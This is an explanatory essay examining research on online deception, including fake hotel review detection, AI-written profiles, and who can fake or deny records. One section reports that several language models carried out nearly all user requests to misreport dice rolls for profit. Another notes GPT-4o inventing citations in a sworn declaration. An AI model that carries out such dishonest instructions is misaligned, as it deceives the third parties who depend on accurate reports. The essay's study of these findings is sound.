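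The strangers' combined impressions correlated with the profile owners' actual personalities at .41 for openness, .39 for extraversion, .27 for conscientiousness and .22 for agreeableness. The correlation for neuroticism was .13, which chance could explain. Individual raters did worse, with correlations from .25 for extraversion down to .06 for neuroticism. Even for openness, the combined impressions accounted for only about a sixth of the variation. That's respectable for strangers, but their impressions were far from identical to the owners' actual personalities.

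Hancock's claim about the four good friends is also only partly right. For the 133 Americans, Back and colleagues combined friends' ratings with the profile owners' ratings of themselves. The other 103 people were Germans on the networks StudiVZ and SchuelerVZ, and their "actual" personality was measured only by their own ratings.

A correlation also can't detect an exaggeration that everyone shares. If every profile made its owner seem one point more outgoing, the correlation would stay the same. In the dating study, profile height and gender predicted true height almost perfectly, although more than half the men had overstated their height. Back and colleagues tested idealization more directly by asking people what they would ideally be like. These ideals did not significantly predict the strangers' impressions once the researchers accounted for actual personality. That is good evidence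 against the idea that profiles show a fantasy self, but this test would also miss a uniform exaggeration.

It also doesn't answer Hancock's question of whether his friends' lives could really be as good as they looked. A page can give an honest impression of someone as outgoing and still show only the best two weeks of their year.

Back and colleagues suggested that friends keep profiles accurate, because they know the owner and can see and post on the profile. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't compare profiles that friends could see with profiles that friends couldn't.

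### Records without acquaintances

*Warrants and Deception in Computer Mediated Communication* (Warkentin, Woodworth and colleagues, 2010), a survey that Hancock coauthored two years before the talk, compares records and audiences more directly. In it, 132 students answered questions about their lies in email, instant messages, forums, chat rooms and social networking sites. The feature-based model predicts honesty in forums because they keep a record and give people time to think. But students reported about as much lying in forums as in instant messages, and roughly twice as much as in email.

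Students lied less in a medium when they knew most of their contacts offline. They had lied about an average of 0.77 out of five basic facts, such as age and occupation, compared with 1.23 for students who knew few or none. After accounting for this, using a real name or photograph made no significant difference to how much students lied.

This result has two problems. Students were asked whether they had "lied, misrepresented or omitted information", so a student who sensibly kept her age from strangers in a chat room counted as deceptive. The published table also contains an error. It shows that no forum users gave a real name, 13 percent used a photograph and 23 percent knew most of their contacts. Those shares add up to an average of 0.36 such links per person, but the table gives 1.36, while the totals for the other four media are correct. Every forum user seems to have been recorded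 as giving a real name. If so, the analysis may have understated how useful real names are.

Of the results here, only the one for email leaves open the possibility that a lasting record makes people more honest. Students were about as honest in email as on social networking sites, even though few had a photograph attached to their email and nearly all had one on their social networking profile. Warkentin and colleagues thought email's permanence and slow pace might partly explain this, and called for experiments to separate those features from the effect of being identifiable.

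## Detecting written lies, before and after AI-generated text

Hancock told his TED audience that computers can analyze lies that leave a record. He showed them two reviews of the James Hotel, one by a guest and one by somebody who had never been there, and asked which was fake. Slightly more than half chose correctly. He said his team's program was "much more accurate than humans can be".

It isn't hard to detect lies better than people do. The 54 percent accuracy that Hancock quoted matches the average in *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), which covered 206 documents and 24,483 judges. The judges worked in real time, with no training or aids. They recognized 61 percent of truths but only 47 percent of lies, so they leaned toward believing people.

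Outside the lab, it's sensible to lean toward believing messages. In the texting study by Reynolds and colleagues, about 90 percent of messages were honest, so a student who believed every message would have been right that often but would have missed every lie.

*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) describes two explanations researchers have proposed for people's low accuracy in detecting lies. Either people rely on the wrong cues, or there are hardly any right ones to find. The talk used both explanations, but a computer program can help only if the first is correct, because it also needs differences between lies and truths to tell them apart.

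### The hotel-review study

To find out whether written lies contain usable cues, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, needed reviews that they knew were fake. Hancock was one of the four authors. They paid 400 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, a dollar each to write one. The workers had to imagine that they worked in a hotel's marketing department and that their boss wanted a realistic, flattering review from a supposed customer. (One worker submitted 114 words after five seconds, presumably having written them before starting the clock.)

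The reviews covered the 20 Chicago hotels with the most reviews on TripAdvisor. The team took the genuine ones from the 6,977 TripAdvisor reviews of those hotels. They kept only five-star reviews in English of at least 150 characters, and dropped those by first-time reviewers, which seemed more likely to be fake. They then chose 400 of the remaining 2,124 to match the fakes in length. Nobody checked that the 400 reviewers had stayed at the hotels, so a few of the "genuine" reviews may be fake too.

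Three students each judged 160 of the reviews and got 62, 57 and 53 percent right. One called fewer than 12 percent fake, although half were.

The team trained the program on reviews of 16 hotels, tested it on reviews of the other four, and repeated this until the program had classified the reviews of all 20. The program used the words in each review, pairs of neighboring words, and 80 categories from psychological software, such as positive emotion and leisure. It classified 89.8 percent of the reviews correctly. Its accuracy was 89.6 percent with only words and word pairs and 76.8 percent with only the psychological categories, so adding the categories to the words and word pairs improved accuracy very little.

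Genuine reviews used more words about the physical place, such as "bathroom", "floor", "small" and "location". Fake reviews more often used "I", "my husband", "vacation", "luxury" and "Chicago". This makes sense, because someone who has never been to the hotel can invent a travel companion more easily than they can describe the rooms accurately. The frequent "I" was more surprising, since earlier research had found that liars avoid it. Ott and colleagues suspected that the fake reviewers were trying to prove they had been there.

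These patterns hold only on average. The paper prints two reviews of the James, and the genuine one uses "I" and "business" twice each, although the program treats both words as signs of a fake.

### Other reviews and other writers

In *Towards a General Rule for Identifying Deceptive Opinion Spam* (2014), Li, Ott and colleagues trained a program on the words in the Chicago hotel reviews. It did fairly well when tested on reviews of New York hotels and Chicago restaurants, but barely better than chance on reviews of doctors.

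Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013), in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, tried the method on reviews that Yelp's filter had removed as suspicious. Even a program trained on Yelp reviews was much less accurate than Ott and colleagues had reported. The table gives results for programs that used single words.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago hotels, paid fakes | Other Chicago hotels, paid fakes | 88% |
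| Chicago hotels, paid fakes | New York hotels, paid fakes | 80% |
| Chicago hotels, paid fakes | Chicago restaurants, paid fakes | 79% |
| Chicago hotels, paid fakes | Doctors, paid fakes | 55% |
| Chicago hotels, Yelp's filtered reviews | Other filtered reviews of the same kind | 68% |

Better methods can narrow some of these gaps. *Cross-domain Fake Review Detection Based on Deep Learning MultiLevel Generic Features Extraction* reports 78 percent for reviews of doctors. The Yelp result is more worrying because it may be closer to what a review site faces. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the filtered reviews used much the same words as the rest, and thought that real fakers might try harder than people paid a dollar. But nobody knows how many of the filtered reviews were fake, and mislabeled reviews would also lower the accuracy.

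Accuracy was much higher, at 86 percent, with information about how the reviewers behaved on the site. But Yelp's filter probably looks at behavior too, so a program that uses behavior may be reproducing Yelp's decisions without being any better at finding lies.

Li and colleagues also asked 14 hotel employees to write fake praise for their own hotels and fake complaints about a local competitor. The praise had plenty of spatial detail because the employees knew their hotels. The cue Hancock described, a lack of spatial detail, therefore suggests that a writer hasn't seen the place, not necessarily that the writer is lying. A program trained on the employees' fake reviews could still tell them from customers' reviews about 80 percent of the time. Exaggerated feeling and overuse of "I" were more reliable signs of fake reviews across the groups.

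All this fits Hancock's caveat that different lies have different patterns of language. But it also weakens his warning that liars leave their words around for him "to analyze with some computer algorithms", because a program must first learn from hundreds of known lies of the right kind. Researchers can buy fake hotel reviews for a dollar each, but they can't easily collect 400 real lies that people have emailed to relatives.

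### A worked illustration

Even 90 percent accuracy is much less useful when fakes are rare. Suppose 50 of a site's 1,000 reviews are fake, and a detector is right 90 percent of the time on both fake and genuine reviews. It flags 45 of the 50 fakes, but also 95 of the 950 genuine reviews. Only 45 of its 140 flags are correct, or about a third. If the site deleted every flagged review, it would remove about two genuine reviews for each fake.

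The 5 percent is an invented figure, and the true share of fake reviews is hard to measure. Ott, Cardie and Hancock called studies of it "elusive" in *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities* (2012). Yelp had filtered about 14 percent of the hotel reviews that Mukherjee and colleagues collected. If 14 percent of reviews were fake, 59 percent of those flagged by the same detector would be fake.

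Mukherjee and colleagues saw this problem in their own results. They used a score out of 100 that combines how many fakes a program catches with how many of its flags are correct. For hotels, the score was about 69 when half the reviews were ones Yelp had filtered, but 32 with Yelp's actual proportions.

### When an AI writes the review

Ott and colleagues needed about two weeks and $400 in wages to collect their 400 fake reviews. A language model can write that many in minutes for almost nothing, so astroturfing no longer requires many paid writers. Astroturfers still need accounts to post from, and accounts with a believable history are harder to produce than the reviews.

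AI also changes the patterns that detectors look for. In *Linguistic Markers of AI-Generated Text Versus Human-Generated Text* (2023), Markowitz, Hancock and Bailenson compared ChatGPT's hotel reviews and news headlines with human ones. The AI text was more analytic, emotional and descriptive, but harder to read. Programs could tell the two apart with 66 to 86 percent accuracy. In the published version, which the Stanford Social Media Lab lists under a different title, they call the AI's reviews "inherently false" because ChatGPT has never stayed in a hotel.

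That label fits a review that ChatGPT makes up by itself, but it's misleading when a guest who really stayed at the hotel dictates three complaints about the shower and asks ChatGPT to write them up. A detector of AI text might flag this true review, but it would miss a fake one that a hotel manager typed by hand. Detecting AI text and detecting lies are separate tasks, and AI has made them easier to confuse.

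Someone who knows the old cues can also avoid them. Li and colleagues warned in 2014 that well-trained writers could learn to produce fakes without the usual signs. With AI, a faker doesn't need that training and can ask for fewer superlatives and a mention of the bathroom's size.

Asking a chatbot whether a statement is true may not help much. According to the title of a Markowitz and Hancock study listed by the Stanford lab, generative AI is "more truth-biased than humans", meaning that it is even more likely than people to judge a statement honest.

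### Profiles, resumes and messages

Researchers use the term AI-mediated communication for messages between people that an AI has written, changed or suggested. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) report six experiments in which 4,600 people read self-descriptions of the kind found in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb host pages, and guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one. In the three main experiments they were right 50 to 52 percent of the time. Paying them for correct answers didn't help, and neither did telling them after each guess whether they were right.

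The readers agreed with each other more than chance would predict, so they must have shared some wrong ideas. They took family stories and the word "I" as signs of a human, although both were about as common in the AI's texts. They also tended to take bad grammar as a sign of AI, but people made more grammatical mistakes than the AI did.

The researchers selected AI texts that had the features readers trusted. Readers judged 66 percent of these texts to be human-written, compared with 52 percent of the texts that humans had written.

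In the hotel study, paid fakers used "I" and mentioned their families more than real guests did. Jakesch and colleagues found that readers associate these same details with a real person. A reader who trusts a review because it mentions an anniversary with "my husband" is relying on the part that is easiest to invent.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because they used models from before ChatGPT. Those models made mistakes that people could see. When a separate group marked texts as nonsensical or repetitive, without guessing who wrote them, their marks identified the AI texts with 59 percent accuracy. Current models rarely write nonsense in a short profile, so that small advantage has probably disappeared.

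Jakesch and colleagues suggested giving AI an "accent", a style that is clearly not human, so that readers could recognize it without a label. This could work for companies that want to be open about using AI, but someone who wanted to deceive readers would choose a model without the accent.

Most AI help with wording isn't a lie. Jakesch and colleagues thought it hardly necessary to label every message written with autocorrect or a suggested reply. An applicant who asks an AI to tidy a true account of her last job misleads nobody. She lies if she knowingly lets the text create a false belief, for example by leaving in a promotion that the AI invented. She also lies if she says she wrote the text herself, or submits it where the employer is testing her writing.

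Dating messages are harder to classify. A match who enjoys the jokes will think the sender is funny. But people have always asked their friends what to write back, and few would call that lying.

### Leaving the lie to the machine

People who like to think of themselves as honest may find it easier to benefit from a lie if an AI tells it for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with dice in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). People saw ten rolls in private and earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and up to six cents for a 6. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a program do it, and those who used the program instructed it in different ways.

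| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to use the program, gave nearly the same results. Köbis and colleagues favor the explanation that a vague instruction is easier on the conscience. Someone who turns a dial toward profit never has to say "report a six when I roll a two". The 15 percent figure may exaggerate the effect, though, because anyone who set the dial even one notch away from accuracy counted as a partial cheat.

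In another experiment, 390 people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, as they would for a chatbot. They described about a quarter of their instructions as requests to cheat, and there was no clear sign that they asked AI to cheat more than they asked other humans. About half of the human helpers refused to cheat fully, even though they lost money by refusing. Köbis and colleagues found that GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98 percent of such requests, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79 percent. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' cheating more than general reminders about honesty did. All four models are old now, and newer ones may behave differently.

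A request to "make my resume more impressive" is as vague as the dial, even though it's in ordinary language. It leaves the AI to decide whether to present the truth more favorably or make something up, and the applicant can avoid looking closely at the result. Köbis and colleagues mention a real tool of this kind, which turned users' vague guidance into reviews with specific false claims and led to sanctions. A friend helping with the resume might at least ask whether a promotion it lists really happened.

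Still, cheating an experimenter out of a few cents is very different from lying to a colleague. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) is a little more reassuring about how people treat each other. When their partners couldn't tell, people handed about 41 percent of their decisions to an AI, but average payoffs hardly changed. The study didn't measure lying, so it doesn't contradict the dice experiments, but it suggests that hidden AI use doesn't necessarily leave the other person worse off.

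### Records that people can fake or deny

Hancock's warning that a lie leaves copies on two computers depends on people accepting those copies as proof. AI makes it much easier to fabricate an email thread or a recorded conversation. It also lets a liar who is caught by a real recording claim that it's fake. The liar doesn't need to use AI for this, as long as people know what it can do.

A screenshot proves very little when one person made it and nobody else has the original. An email stored on the sender's computer, the recipient's computer and the mail company's server is much harder to fake or deny, because the copies have to match. The two copies that Hancock mentioned are therefore more useful than ever, provided that somebody compares them.

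Records can also expose a false statement that nobody intended, as happened to Hancock in 2024. He used GPT-4o to help draft a sworn expert declaration defending a Minnesota law on election deepfakes. The declaration cited two articles that don't exist and gave the wrong authors for a third, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion to Exclude* (2025). In Techdirt's *Professor Apologizes For Using Fake AI-Generated Citations*, Hancock explains that he had typed "[cite]" as a reminder to himself and hadn't meant the AI to fill it in. Anyone can look up a journal article, so the law's opponents were able to check. Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief* reports that they tried one of the links, which didn't work, and found that the article didn't exist. Hancock admitted the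 errors, and the judge accepted that they were unintentional but excluded the declaration.

### What AI leaves in place

AI doesn't remove the limits on lying that come from meeting in person or from readers who already know the facts. If a man who is 5'8" claims to be six feet tall in his dating profile, his date will still see his real height when they meet. And if a man's text to his sister turns out to be false, she will blame him even if an AI program suggested the words.

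AI matters more for qualities of the sender that readers used to infer from the writing itself. A warm, fluent message was once modest evidence that the sender was warm and fluent, or had at least made an effort. Jakesch and colleagues worried that AI would make such signals worthless. A date or a job interview will reveal some of the difference between the sender and the message, but only after the message has influenced the reader's decision to meet.

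These limits do little to restrain a fake hotel reviewer, but a review site can add its own by accepting reviews only from people who have paid for a room. The faker then has to buy a night's stay for each review, which costs far more than the dollar AI saved.
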